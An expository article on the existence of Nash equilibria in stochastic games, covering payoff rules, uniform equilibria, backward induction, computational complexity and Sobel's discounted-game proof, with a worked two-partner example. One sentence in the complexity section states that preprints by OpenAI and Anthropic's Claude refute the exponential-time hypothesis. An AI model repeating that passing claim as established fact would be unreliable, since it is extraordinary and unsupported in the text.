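# Nash equilibria in undiscounted nonzero-sum stochastic games: finite and infinite horizons

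## What is a stochastic game, and what counts as an equilibrium of one?

A stochastic game models people, firms or governments that interact repeatedly in circumstances that their choices help to change. At each stage of play, the game is in one of several states, and the players choose their actions simultaneously. The state and the actions determine what each player earns at that stage and how likely each state is at the next. Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, gives climate policy as an example. A country pays to cut its emissions today, which lowers the chance of a lasting turn for the worse, and every country's payoff depends on what the others do.

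Shapley (1953) introduced the model in *Stochastic Games*, assuming that play ends with probability 1. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, by Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp (1966), studied the case in which play never ends. Both papers consider two-player games in which one player wins what the other loses. Later authors allowed any number of players, whose interests may partly coincide, and asked whether such a game always has a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategies such that no player can gain by changing only her own.

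Whether an equilibrium is known to exist depends on how the players value a stream of payoffs. One always exists if the game must end by a stage that everyone knows in advance, or if the game is endless and the players discount future payoffs at a constant rate. In an endless game without discounting, an approximate equilibrium always exists for two players, but nobody knows whether one always exists for three or more.

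### The model

A finite stochastic game consists of five things:

- a finite set of players;
- a finite set of states;
- for each player and each state, a finite set of available actions;
- a stage payoff function r, which gives every player's payoff for each state and each action profile (one action per player);
- a transition function q, where q(z′ | z, a) is the probability that the next state is z′ if the current state is z and the players choose the action profile a.

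Every player sees the current state and remembers all earlier states and actions. A stochastic game with only one state is a repeated game, and one with only one player is a Markov decision process, the standard model of one person's choices over time under uncertainty. A two-player game is zero-sum if the payoffs always add up to zero. Nonzero-sum games need not meet this condition.

In a small example, two partners run a business, and at each stage each partner chooses to cooperate or defect. The entries below give Partner 1's payoff first.

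| | Partner 2 cooperates | Partner 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1 cooperates** | 3, 3; the partnership continues | 0, 4; it ends with probability 0.6 |
| **Partner 1 defects** | 4, 0; it ends with probability 0.6 | 2, 2; it ends with probability 0.6 |

The game has two states, "running" and "dissolved". Once the partnership dissolves, both partners receive 0 at every later stage. If it survives a defection, which happens with probability 0.4, the partners face the same choice again with the same payoffs.

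In a single stage, each partner gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (4 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 2 rather than 0 if the other defects). Her only reason to cooperate is that defecting puts the partnership, and so her future payoffs, at risk. That reason disappears if the other partner defects, because the risk is 0.6 whether one or both defect. Cooperating would then lower her stage payoff by 2 without reducing the risk.

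### Strategies

A strategy specifies, for every history a player could observe, the probabilities with which she then chooses each of her actions. Three kinds of strategy recur in the theory, differing in how much of the history the player uses.

A *history-dependent* strategy may use the whole history of play, as in "cooperate until my partner defects, then defect for as long as the partnership lasts". In a *Markov* strategy, the action probabilities depend only on the current state and the stage number, as in "cooperate at stages 1 to 9 and defect at stage 10". In a *stationary* strategy, they depend only on the current state. A stationary strategy in the partnership game is therefore given by a single number, the probability of cooperating while the business is running. Every stationary strategy is Markov, and every Markov strategy is history-dependent.

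In an equilibrium in stationary strategies, every player uses a stationary strategy, and no player can gain by switching to any other strategy, including one that depends on the whole history.

History matters because it allows threats. The players can agree on a course of play and add that, if one of them departs from it, the others will from then on hold her payoff as low as they can. That lowest level is her *minmax value*:

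min over the others' strategies of (max over her own strategies of her payoff).

Where the minimum or maximum does not exist, the definition uses the infimum or supremum. In the partnership game, a partner's harshest punishment is to defect at every stage. The best reply is also to defect, which earns 2 per stage for an expected 1/0.6 = 5/3 stages, or 10/3 in total. This total averages to 0 over infinitely many stages, so each partner's minmax value in the long-run average is 0.

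### Ways of adding up payoffs

A strategy profile σ assigns one strategy to each player. Let g₁, g₂, g₃, … be the payoffs a given player receives at successive stages when the players follow σ. These payoffs are random because players may randomize and chance affects the state. E denotes the expected value under σ.

In a game with last stage T, the *T-stage payoff* is

E[(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T) / T].

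Some authors use the plain sum instead. Dividing by T doesn't change the equilibria, but it changes which gains count as small, which matters for approximate equilibria.

The *discounted payoff* with discount factor β, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, is

(1 − β) · E[g₁ + βg₂ + β²g₃ + …].

The factor 1 − β keeps the scale fixed, so a payoff of 3 at every stage is worth 3 for any β. Munk and Solan (2020), in *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games*, write the same formula with the discount rate λ = 1 − β, as most of the literature does, so patience means λ close to 0. One can also interpret β as the probability that the game continues from one stage to the next. A discounted game is then sure to end, but no one can know in advance at which stage.

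The *long-run average payoff* gives no stage more weight than another. One would like to define it as the limit of the T-stage averages as T grows, but the limit may not exist. Neyman gives a stream that pays 1 at stages 1 to 3, 0 at stages 4 to 26, 1 at stages 27 to 255, 0 at stages 256 to 3,124, and so on in ever longer blocks. Its average is about 0.12 after 26 stages, 0.91 after 255 and 0.07 after 3,124, and it never settles. The definition therefore has to use either the limit inferior, the lowest level to which the averages keep returning, or the limit superior, the highest such level:

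E[lim inf (g₁ + … + g_T) / T], or the same with lim sup.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Stochastic game* entry uses the limit superior for the zero-sum case. A more demanding convention uses the limit inferior for the proposed equilibrium and the limit superior for every deviation from it. Any equilibrium under this convention is also an equilibrium when either limit is used throughout.

The partnership game shows that the rules can assign very different payoffs to the same behavior. The numbers are one partner's payoffs when the business is running in the initial state.

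| Payoff rule | Both always cooperate | Both always defect | She always defects, her partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 10 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| β = 0.2 | 3 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| β = 0.9 | 3 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Long-run average | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An impatient partner (β = 0.2) prefers exploiting a cooperator to cooperating, but a patient one does not. The 4 that she gets at the start has no effect on her long-run average payoff, because no finite number of stages affects the average.

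### Absorbing, recursive and quitting games

Much of the work on endless games concerns classes with a simple structure. A state is *absorbing* if play that reaches it never leaves, and an *absorbing game* is a stochastic game with only one state that is not absorbing. Since nothing of interest happens after absorption, authors usually replace each absorbing state with a fixed payoff that the players receive at every later stage. The partnership game is an absorbing game, with dissolution as its absorbing state.

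A *recursive game* pays nothing until play reaches an absorbing state. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, write θ for the stage at which absorption occurs and r(a) for the payoff attached to the action profile a that brings it about. A player's payoff in a recursive absorbing game is then

E[r(a at stage θ) · 1{θ < ∞}],

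where the last factor equals 1 if absorption ever occurs and 0 if it does not. Endless play without absorption therefore pays 0. This agrees with the long-run average: the zeros before absorption take up finitely many stages, and the absorbing payoff fills all the others.

In a *quitting game*, which is both recursive and absorbing, each player has two actions, continue and quit. The game ends as soon as anyone quits, with payoffs that depend on who quit at that stage. Simon, Solan and Tomkowicz (2026), in *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration*, treat quitting games as the simplest stopping games. In a general stopping game, the payoffs from stopping may also vary with time and with chance events that the players observe.

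While a quitting game lasts, the only possible history is that everyone has continued so far. A strategy is therefore a list of quitting probabilities, one for each stage, and every strategy is a Markov strategy. Even so, a quitting game may have no equilibrium in stationary strategies. In *Uniform Equilibrium*, Solan describes a three-player example, studied earlier by Flesch and colleagues. It has an equilibrium in which Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage, Player 2 does so at the second, and Player 3 at the third, after which the cycle repeats. The game has no stationary equilibrium, and stationary profiles do not even come arbitrarily close to being one.

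The partnership game is not recursive, because the partners receive payoffs while the business runs. It is not a quitting game either, because a defection ends the business only six times out of ten.

### Exact, approximate and uniform equilibrium

Write γᵢ(σ) for player i's payoff under the profile σ, by whichever rule applies, and γᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) for her payoff if she switches to the strategy τ while the others keep to σ. The profile σ is an *ε-equilibrium* if

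γᵢ(τ, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ γᵢ(σ) + ε

for every player i and every strategy τ. No player can then gain more than ε by deviating alone. A *Nash equilibrium* is the case ε = 0.

Whether a given profile passes this test depends on the payoff rule. Under the long-run average, permanent cooperation by both partners is an exact equilibrium. A partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation has a 0.4 chance of keeping her 3, so her expected average falls to 1.2, and further defections only lower it. With discounting, a defection gains 1 at once but with probability 0.6 loses a future worth 3 per stage. Defecting does not benefit her if 1 ≤ 0.6 · 3β/(1 − β), which holds when β is at least 5/14, or about 0.36. In the T-stage game, mutual cooperation is never an exact equilibrium, however large T is, because a defection at the last stage has no later consequences. The best deviation is to defect only at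 that stage, which raises the T-stage average by 1/T. Permanent cooperation is therefore a 1/T-equilibrium, which is a very good approximate equilibrium when T is large.

The most demanding of the standard concepts for endless play builds on this last observation. It requires one profile that works for every long horizon at once, so that the players need not know when the game will end. A payoff vector v is a *uniform equilibrium payoff* if, for every ε > 0, there are a profile σ and a number T₀ such that, for every T ≥ T₀, every player i and every strategy τ,

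- player i's T-stage payoff under σ is at least vᵢ − ε, and
- her T-stage payoff if she deviates to τ is at most vᵢ + ε.

(The full definition has one such number vᵢ for each initial state.) Taking τ to be her own equilibrium strategy shows that her payoff under σ is within ε of vᵢ. The two conditions also imply that no deviation gains more than 2ε, and the factor of 2 doesn't matter because ε can be arbitrarily small.

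In the partnership game, (3, 3) and (0, 0) are both uniform equilibrium payoffs. If both partners always cooperate, each averages exactly 3 over every horizon, and no deviation raises a partner's average over T stages above 3 + 1/T. If both always defect, neither can collect more than 10/3 in total by changing her own strategy, so her average over T stages tends to 0 as T grows. A game can thus have several uniform equilibrium payoffs, some much worse for everybody than others, and proving that one exists does not establish which one the players should expect.

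Solan's definition also requires the profile to be an ε-equilibrium in every discounted game whose discount factor β is close enough to 1. For finite games this requirement is redundant, by an argument that can be drawn from Neyman's treatment of time preferences. Every discounted payoff is a weighted average of T-stage payoffs, with weight T(1 − β)²β^(T−1) on horizon T. As β approaches 1, the total weight on horizons shorter than any fixed T₀ goes to zero. A profile that is an approximate equilibrium over all long horizons is therefore also an approximate equilibrium for all discount factors near 1.

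Solan and Vieille point out that for recursive absorbing games with positive absorbing payoffs, the uniform concept coincides with the simpler one based on the expected final payoff. The payoff in such a game is 0 before absorption and positive afterwards, so the average over the first T stages can only rise with T, and it approaches the final payoff from below. A deviation that does not improve a player's expected final payoff therefore does not improve the player's expected average over any finite horizon either, up to an error that vanishes as T grows.

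### Why existence is several questions

Discounting doesn't change which strategies players can use in an endless game, but it changes the payoff function that ranks them, and a proof that an equilibrium exists for one payoff function may not work for the other. It also matters whether the equilibrium must be exact or only approximate, as Hugh Everett showed in the 1950s with a guessing game that uses two players and one coin.

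Player 1 hides a coin heads up or tails up, and Player 2 guesses which. If Player 2 is right, she wins 1 from Player 1 and the game ends. If she wrongly guesses heads, the game ends with no payment. If she wrongly guesses tails, they play again, and if they play forever, neither is paid. This is a quitting game, in which Player 1 quits by hiding tails and Player 2 quits by guessing heads.

Suppose that at every stage Player 2 guesses heads with a small probability ε and tails otherwise. Whenever the coin is tails up, she wins immediately with probability 1 − ε. Whenever it is heads up, she either wins or plays on, and if Player 1 hides heads forever, she eventually wins. So she wins with probability at least 1 − ε whatever Player 1 does. Since she can never get more than 1, any profile in which she plays this way is an ε-equilibrium.

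However, this game has no exact equilibrium. Player 2 can secure payoffs arbitrarily close to 1, so in an exact equilibrium she would have to receive 1. But Player 1 has a reply to each of her strategies that keeps her payoff below 1. If she never guesses heads, he hides heads forever and she gets 0. If she guesses heads with positive probability at some stage, he hides heads before the first such stage and tails at that stage, so she risks losing her prize. The game does have an exact equilibrium if the last stage is known or payoffs are discounted.

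For undiscounted games with an infinite horizon, the sensible question is whether an ε-equilibrium exists for every ε > 0, or whether a uniform equilibrium payoff exists. If the last stage is known, backward induction shows that an equilibrium exists, and Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their own problem to the infinite horizon. Fink and Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that discounted games have equilibria, and Matthew Sobel gave another proof in 1971. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that undiscounted two-player zero-sum games have ε-equilibria for every ε > 0, and Vieille extended the result to all two-player games in 2000.

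For more than two players, mathematicians have positive answers only for particular classes of games, including three-player absorbing games, games of perfect information (at most one player has a real choice in each state) and irreducible games (whatever the players do, play keeps returning to the same set of states). In July 2026 Neyman still described the general question as open. In November 2026 Simon and colleagues proved that every three-player stopping game has an ε-equilibrium, but said they did not know whether this holds for more than three players without an added condition on the players' information.

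| Payoff rule | Two players | Three or more players |
|---|---|---|
| Known last stage T | Exact equilibrium in every game | Exact equilibrium in every game |
| Discounted, β < 1 | Exact equilibrium in every game, in stationary strategies | Exact equilibrium in every game, in stationary strategies |
| Undiscounted and endless | Uniform equilibrium payoff in every game, though an exact equilibrium may not exist | The hard case: existence known for special classes, open in general |

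## Why does every game with a fixed last stage have an equilibrium?

If play stops after a known stage T, only finitely many histories can occur. A player can therefore list every complete plan for the T stages, and choosing one at the start amounts to playing the whole game. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, calls this "unrolling" the game. John Nash proved around 1950 that every one-shot game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium, so the unrolled game has one too.

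The unrolled game in this argument is enormous. In the partnership game with ten stages, a plan must cover 349,525 histories in which the business is still running, so each partner has 2^349,525 plans to choose from. The equilibrium may also depend on the whole history of play and rely on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Backward induction avoids these problems by solving the last stage first, using the result to solve the stage before, and continuing back to the start.

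### Nash's theorem

A *mixed action* is a probability distribution over a player's actions. By Nash's theorem, every one-shot game with finitely many players, each with finitely many actions, has a profile of mixed actions from which no player gains by deviating alone.

The theorem would be false without mixed strategies. If Everett's coin game lasts one stage, Player 2 wins when her guess matches the coin. If Player 1 were certain to hide a particular side, she would guess it, and he would then rather hide the other.

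One proof starts from an arbitrary profile x and works out, for each player i and each action a, how much she would gain by switching to a. Write gainᵢ(a) for this amount, or 0 if she would lose by switching. Then adjust her probabilities by the rule

new xᵢ(a) = (xᵢ(a) + gainᵢ(a)) / (1 + sum of gainᵢ(b) over all her actions b).

The adjusted profile depends continuously on x, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem the rule leaves some profile unchanged. At that profile, the actions a player uses cannot all earn more than their own average, so at least one of them has a gain of 0. If any of the player's other actions had a positive gain, the rule would lower the probability of the zero-gain action, and the profile would change. Every gain is therefore 0, so no player can gain by deviating, and the profile is an equilibrium.

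### From the last stage to the first

Let Vᵢᵗ(z) stand for player i's expected total payoff from stage t to stage T if the state at stage t is z. (The t is a label, not a power.) Nothing follows the last stage, so set Vᵢᵀ⁺¹(z) = 0 for every player and state. Then take the stages in the order T, T − 1, …, 1, and do the following for every state z:

1. Form the one-shot game Gₜ(z), in which the action profile a gives player i the payoff rᵢ(z, a) + Σ q(z′ | z, a) · Vᵢᵗ⁺¹(z′), where the sum runs over all possible next states z′.
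2. Choose an equilibrium of Gₜ(z) in mixed actions. Nash's theorem guarantees that there is one.
3. Let Vᵢᵗ(z) be player i's expected payoff in that equilibrium.

The sum in the first step is the *continuation value*, player i's expected payoff from the rest of the game. In state z at stage t, the players use the mixed actions chosen for Gₜ(z). These actions depend only on the state and the stage, so their strategies are Markov.

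It remains to show that no player can gain by switching to another strategy, even one that depends on the whole history. If the others keep to their strategies, player i cannot gain at the last stage, because the others' mixed actions are part of an equilibrium of the game she faces there. Now suppose that from stage t + 1 onward she can get at most Vᵢᵗ⁺¹(z′) in any state z′. If she takes some action in state z at stage t, her total from then on is at most that action's payoff in Gₜ(z), which already includes the most she can get later. That payoff is at most Vᵢᵗ(z), again because the others play their part of an equilibrium. So she cannot gain from stage t onward either, and repeating this step back to stage 1 shows that she cannot gain in the whole game.

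This argument works from any state at any stage, so the strategies are optimal after every history, including those that occur only if a player deviates. Such a profile is a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) states that every game with finite state and action sets and a bounded horizon has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in Markov strategies.

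The proof does not need discounting. Discounting keeps an infinite sum of payoffs finite, and as Farina notes, a sum of T payoffs cannot diverge anyway. If the players do discount, the only change is to multiply the continuation value by β. The players may have different discount factors, and the payoffs and transition probabilities may change from stage to stage, because the induction handles each stage separately.

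Everett's game, which has no exact equilibrium when it is endless, illustrates the method. Suppose Player 2 wins with probability v if play moves on to the next stage. If she guesses heads with probability x, she wins with probability x + (1 − x)v when the coin is heads up and 1 − x when it is tails up. In equilibrium these are equal, which makes her chance of winning 1/(2 − v). After the last stage v = 0, so her chance is 1/2 with one stage left, 2/3 with two, and k/(k + 1) with k stages left. With k stages left, she guesses heads with probability 1/(k + 1), and Player 1 hides the coin heads up with probability k/(k + 1).

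### The partnership game, solved backward

In the partnership game, nothing follows the last stage, so each partner defects and gets 2. (Payoffs in this example are totals rather than averages.) With two stages left, the business's survival is therefore worth another 2 to each partner. If both cooperate, it certainly survives, and each gets 3 + 2 = 5. If only one defects, she gets 4 immediately and has a 0.4 chance of 2 more, for an expected total of 4.8, while her partner expects only 0.8. If both defect, each expects 2.8.

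| Two stages left | Partner 2 cooperates | Partner 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Partner 1 cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0.8, 4.8 |
| **Partner 1 defects** | 4.8, 0.8 | 2.8, 2.8 |

This game has three equilibria. Mutual cooperation is one, because 5 is more than 4.8, and mutual defection is another, because 2.8 is more than 0.8. In the third, each partner cooperates with probability 10/11. If one partner cooperates with probability p, the other expects 5p + 0.8(1 − p) from cooperating and 4.8p + 2.8(1 − p) from defecting. These are equal when p = 10/11, and each partner then expects about 4.62.

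If the business survived whatever the partners did, the continuation value would add 2 to every payoff in the original table. Defecting would still be better in every case, and by the same reasoning the partners would defect at every earlier stage.

Going back one more stage requires choosing one of the three equilibria, and the choice changes the game that the partners face with three stages left. A surviving business is worth 5 if they will cooperate at the next stage and 2.8 if they will defect.

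| Three stages left | If they cooperate next | If they defect next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 8 each | 5.8 each |
| One defects alone | 6 for her, 2 for her partner | 5.12 for her, 1.12 for her partner |
| Both defect | 4 each | 3.12 each |
| Probability of cooperating in the mixed equilibrium | 0.5 | about 0.75 |
| Expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium | 5 each | about 4.61 each |

Both columns again contain three equilibria, and mutual cooperation is one of them even if the partners expect to defect at both later stages. In general, if a surviving business is worth v to each partner, a partner who defects alone gains 1 and loses 0.6v, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium whenever v is at least 5/3.

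In the best of these equilibria for both partners, they cooperate until the last stage and defect there, which gives each a payoff of 29 over ten stages. If they defect throughout, each has an expected payoff of about 3.33. Permanent defection is also the only equilibrium in stationary strategies, because a partner who cooperates with positive probability at every stage would do so at the last one. Farina notes more generally that stationary strategies are typically not optimal when the horizon is finite, since the best action usually depends on the time left.

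### Infinite sets of states or actions

The induction has to begin at a last stage, T, which every player must know. Otherwise a player at stage T would not know that her continuation value is 0. Play may end before T, by chance or because of the players' actions, but it must not continue past T. An early end can be represented by an absorbing state with payoff 0.

Nash's theorem assumes finite action sets, and without them even a single stage may have no equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger number wins, each player can improve on any strategy by naming larger numbers. Existence results for infinite action sets therefore need further conditions. *Nonzero-sum non-stationary discounted Markov game*, by Jia and Ding, gives conditions under which games with countably many states and actions have equilibria in Markov strategies, for both finite and infinite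 horizons, even if the payoffs are unbounded.

Suppose instead that the players choose from closed intervals, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, and that payoffs vary continuously with their choices. Every one-shot game of this kind has an equilibrium in mixed actions, but backward induction can still fail because the continuation values may jump. Consider a two-stage game in which Player 1 chooses a number x from 0 to 1, and Player 2 sees it and then goes left or right. If Player 2 goes left, Player 1 gets x and Player 2 gets 0. If Player 2 goes right, Player 1 gets 0 and Player 2 gets x − 1/2.

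Player 2 goes left if x is below 1/2 and right if it is above. At exactly 1/2 she is indifferent, so either choice is an equilibrium of the last stage. If she would go right at 1/2, Player 1 has no best choice, because he wants x to be below 1/2 but as close to it as possible. If she would go left, he chooses 1/2 and gets 1/2. With finite action sets, any choice among the equilibria of a later stage leads to an equilibrium of the whole game, but in this example only going left at 1/2 does.

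When several players move at once, a subgame-perfect equilibrium may not exist, however carefully one chooses between continuation equilibria. Robson, Harris and Reny give a simple and otherwise well-behaved example in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information* (1995). They prove that an equilibrium does exist, in this game and in a large class of others, if all players observe the same random signal, which lets them choose between continuation equilibria by a public lottery.

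Random transitions can also help. If the state that Player 2 sees were x plus a random disturbance with a smooth distribution, it would equal 1/2 with probability 0. Her behavior at that point would then not affect Player 1's expected payoff, which would vary continuously with x.

Rieder used a condition of this type in 1979 to extend backward induction to very general state spaces. According to Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *Existence of ε-Nash Equilibria in Nonzero-Sum Borel Stochastic Games*, the condition is *setwise continuity*, which means that the probability of every set of next states varies continuously with the players' actions. Unlike in the finite case, the proof must also show that the equilibria chosen at different states can form a measurable function, because with a continuum of states the expected continuation value at the previous stage would otherwise be undefined.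 Rieder proved that such a choice is possible, and the resulting equilibrium is in Markov strategies.

Mertens and Parthasarathy, in *Equilibria for Discounted Stochastic Games*, keep track of all equilibrium payoffs instead of choosing one equilibrium at each state. In their induction, a payoff belongs to today's set if it is an equilibrium payoff for some choice of tomorrow's payoffs from tomorrow's sets. Their theorem is about discounted games with infinitely many stages, but it also covers games with T stages, because payoffs may depend on the date and can be set to 0 after stage T. They require stronger continuity than Rieder does. A small change in actions must change the probabilities of all sets of next states by a uniformly small amount. This excludes most games in which today's actions determine tomorrow's state with certainty, like the two-stage example. If the action sets are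 finite, however, the requirement holds automatically, even with infinitely many states.

A stage where only one player moves and chance plays no part does not require such continuity. *Dynamic Games with Almost Perfect Information* (2015) handles these stages by choosing continuation payoffs for which the player has a best action, as in the example where Player 2 goes left at 1/2.

Saldi and colleagues look for an approximate equilibrium, which avoids having to choose exact equilibria at infinitely many states. They divide a compact state space into finitely many small cells, average the payoffs and transition probabilities over each cell, and replace the action sets with finite grids. The resulting finite game has a Markov equilibrium by backward induction. If the payoffs are continuous and the transition probabilities are setwise continuous in both states and actions, then for any ε >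 0, a fine enough discretization yields an equilibrium that is an ε-equilibrium when extended to the original game. They extend the method to noncompact state spaces by first approximating them with compact ones.

### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Backward induction reduces a game with T stages to one-shot games, one for each state and stage. In *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013) show that the work of combining their solutions grows linearly with the number of stages and quadratically with the number of states. For very large state spaces, they also give an algorithm that samples possible next states. Its running time at each state doesn't depend on the size of the state space, but grows exponentially with the horizon.

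These figures are based on the assumption that each one-shot game can be solved, but Nash's theorem provides no fast way to solve one. For two players, finding an equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of problems that always have a solution. A polynomial-time method for two-player games, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, would give one for every problem in the class, but nobody knows such a method. With three or more players, the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational even if every payoff is a whole number, and finding an exact equilibrium is complete for another class, FIXP. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (2022) reports that finding a Markov perfect equilibrium (one that is both Markov and subgame-perfect) is also PPAD-complete, and that deciding whether a stochastic game has an equilibrium without randomization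 is PSPACE-hard.

Approximate equilibria are easier to find, but the guarantees are weak. Suppose that all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Li and Li (2026), in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for two-player games that finds strategies from which neither player can gain more than about 0.30954 by changing strategy. Tang, Ding and Fang (2026), in *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier*, cite a slightly better bound of 0.30919. For m players, the classical bound is 1 − 1/m, and Tang and colleagues improve it to 1 − σ/m for any fixed σ below about 1.5867 when m is large enough.

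Errors of this size soon make the guarantee from backward induction useless. With k stages left, total payoffs range from 0 to k, so an algorithm with a guarantee of 0.309 may leave a player able to gain 0.309k by deviating in that stage's game. Over T stages, a player who deviates at every stage gains at most 0.309 · T(T + 1)/2, or about 0.155(T + 1) per stage. With six or more stages, this bound exceeds 1, which is the most a player could gain per stage under any profile.

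Finding an approximate equilibrium takes more time as the allowed error, ε, gets smaller. For any fixed ε > 0, algorithms for two-player games run in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, for small enough ε, essentially no faster method exists if PPAD-ETH holds, a hypothesis about how long the hardest problems in PPAD take. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the result under the same hypothesis to every ε below 1, if the number of players is large enough for that ε. The paper adds that recent preprints by OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude, which report refutations of the ordinary exponential-time hypothesis, do not directly contradict PPAD-ETH, because PPAD-ETH already allows for speedups of the size reported.

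### How the equilibria multiply

Even if each one-shot game is easy to solve, as in the partnership example, the whole game can have a very large number of equilibria. A partner who defects gets at least 2 immediately, so every equilibrium is worth at least 2 to her at every stage. This is more than the 5/3 needed for cooperation, so every stage but the last has three equilibria to choose from. With T stages the game has 3^(T − 1) equilibria in Markov strategies, or 19,683 for ten stages. If several states offer such choices, the possibilities multiply across states as well as stages.

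Kearns and colleagues handle this with a *Nash selection function*, a rule that picks one equilibrium for every one-shot game. Any such rule produces an equilibrium of the whole game, but different rules may produce different equilibria. The rule matters more if the players have to estimate the payoffs from experience, because a small error may then lead it to select another equilibrium with quite different payoffs. Adalat and colleagues prove that a learning algorithm based on backward induction converges if, among other conditions, the payoffs of the selected equilibrium vary continuously near the true game. This continuity holds, for example, if each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of each one-shot game.

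Players can also let the selection depend on what happened earlier, which creates equilibria that are not Markov. In every Markov equilibrium of the partnership game, both partners cooperate with the same probability at each stage. But suppose there are five stages and the partners agree that only Partner 2 will defect at the first. If both do as agreed and the business survives, they cooperate at the next three stages and defect at the last, which gives them 11 each. If either departs from the agreement, both defect until the end, which gives them about 3.25 each. Partner 1 then expects 0.4 · 11 = 4.4 from cooperating at the first stage and only about 3.3 from defecting. Partner 2 expects 8.4 from defecting and about 6.25 from cooperating. Neither gains by deviating, and each continuation is an equilibrium, so the agreement is subgame-perfect. Mertens and Parthasarathy's method also finds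 equilibria of this kind if the state includes the whole history.

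## How did Sobel prove that discounted games have equilibria?

Backward induction does not work in an endless game because there is no last stage to start from. But discounting shrinks payoffs by the same factor β for each stage of delay, so a player who reaches a given state has the same prospects at stage 5 as at stage 500. It therefore makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which players' behavior depends only on the current state.

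In *Noncooperative Stochastic Games*, Sobel (1971) proved that every stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions and a discount factor below 1 has a Nash equilibrium in stationary strategies. The same strategies form an equilibrium from every initial state. Others had proved this theorem earlier with more elaborate fixed-point theorems, but Sobel needed only Brouwer's, which is also enough to prove Nash's theorem for one-shot games. The paper also covers long-run average payoffs for irreducible games.

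### The zero-sum case

The idea of treating all stages alike comes from Shapley, who in 1953 solved the two-player zero-sum case. His method starts from a guess f(z) of what Player 1 can secure from each state z onward. The guess turns each state into a one-shot zero-sum game, in which the action profile a pays Player 1

r(z, a) + β · Σ q(z′ | z, a) · f(z′).

John von Neumann's minmax theorem implies that this game has a value, an expected payoff that Player 1 can guarantee himself and that Player 2 can stop him from exceeding. The values for all the states form a new guess, and a guess is right if the new guess is equal to it.

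Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. The payoffs in the resulting one-shot games then differ by at most βd, and so do their values. Since β is below 1, the map from guesses to values is a *contraction*, meaning that it shrinks all distances by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's theorem, it leaves exactly one guess unchanged, and applying it repeatedly leads to that guess from any starting point. With β = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the error in the first guess by at least 99 percent. Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* shows that the unchanged guess is the value of the endless game, and that optimal mixed actions in the one-shot games give both players optimal stationary strategies.

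In Shapley's original model, play stops after each stage with probability at least s > 0, and there is no discount factor. *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, a set of lecture notes, shows that the expected total payoff is therefore at most M/s in absolute value if no stage payoff exceeds M in absolute value.

The contraction argument fails for nonzero-sum games because their one-shot games may have several equilibria with different payoffs. In the partnership game, let v be each partner's discounted total from the next stage onward if the business survives. (These totals omit the factor 1 − β, which has no effect on the equilibria.) Mutual defection is always an equilibrium of today's one-shot game, and mutual cooperation is one too if βv is at least 5/3. If the partners cooperate whenever they can, today's payoff jumps from about 2.67 to 4.67 as βv reaches 5/3. Contractions are continuous, so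 the map from v to today's payoff is not a contraction.

Some rules for selecting equilibria produce values that never settle. Suppose β = 0.9 and the partners cooperate if βv is at least 5/3 but less than 10, and otherwise defect. Starting from v = 0, the successive values are 2, 4.8, 7.32, 9.59, 11.63, 6.19, 8.57, 10.71, 12.64, 6.55 and so on. No value maps to itself under this rule, because permanent cooperation would give v = 30, at which the partners would defect, and permanent defection would give v = 3.125, at which they would cooperate. In a game with a known last stage, the same rule would produce an equilibrium.

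Martin Zinkevich, Amy Greenwald and Michael Littman showed that no method of this kind, known as value iteration, can find stationary equilibria in nonzero-sum games generally, whatever selection rule it uses (reported in Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021, *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*). Existence proofs for these games therefore use a fixed point among strategies instead of payoffs.

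### The proof from Brouwer's theorem

The following proof uses Brouwer's theorem, as Sobel's does. Its map comes from MIT's lecture notes *Stochastic Games Supplement* and applies Nash's adjustment rule in every state at once.

*Step 1: Reduce the game to one player's problem.* Take any stationary profile x, in which player i chooses action a in state z with probability xᵢ(z, a). The other players' probabilities depend only on the state, so we can average over their actions. Let r̄ᵢ(z, a) be player i's expected stage payoff from action a in state z, and let q̄ᵢ(z′ | z, a) be the probability that the next state is z′. With the other players' strategies fixed, player i faces a Markov decision process with these payoffs and transition probabilities. Rogers's proof in *Nonzero-Sum Stochastic Games* (1969) is built on the same reduction.

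*Step 2: Find the value of her current strategy and of her best one.* Let Vᵢ(z) be player i's discounted total from state z if everyone follows x. It satisfies

Vᵢ(z) = Σₐ xᵢ(z, a) · [r̄ᵢ(z, a) + β · Σ q̄ᵢ(z′ | z, a) · Vᵢ(z′)].

The most she can get, Wᵢ(z), satisfies the *optimality equation*, in which she always takes the best action:

Wᵢ(z) = maxₐ [r̄ᵢ(z, a) + β · Σ q̄ᵢ(z′ | z, a) · Wᵢ(z′)].

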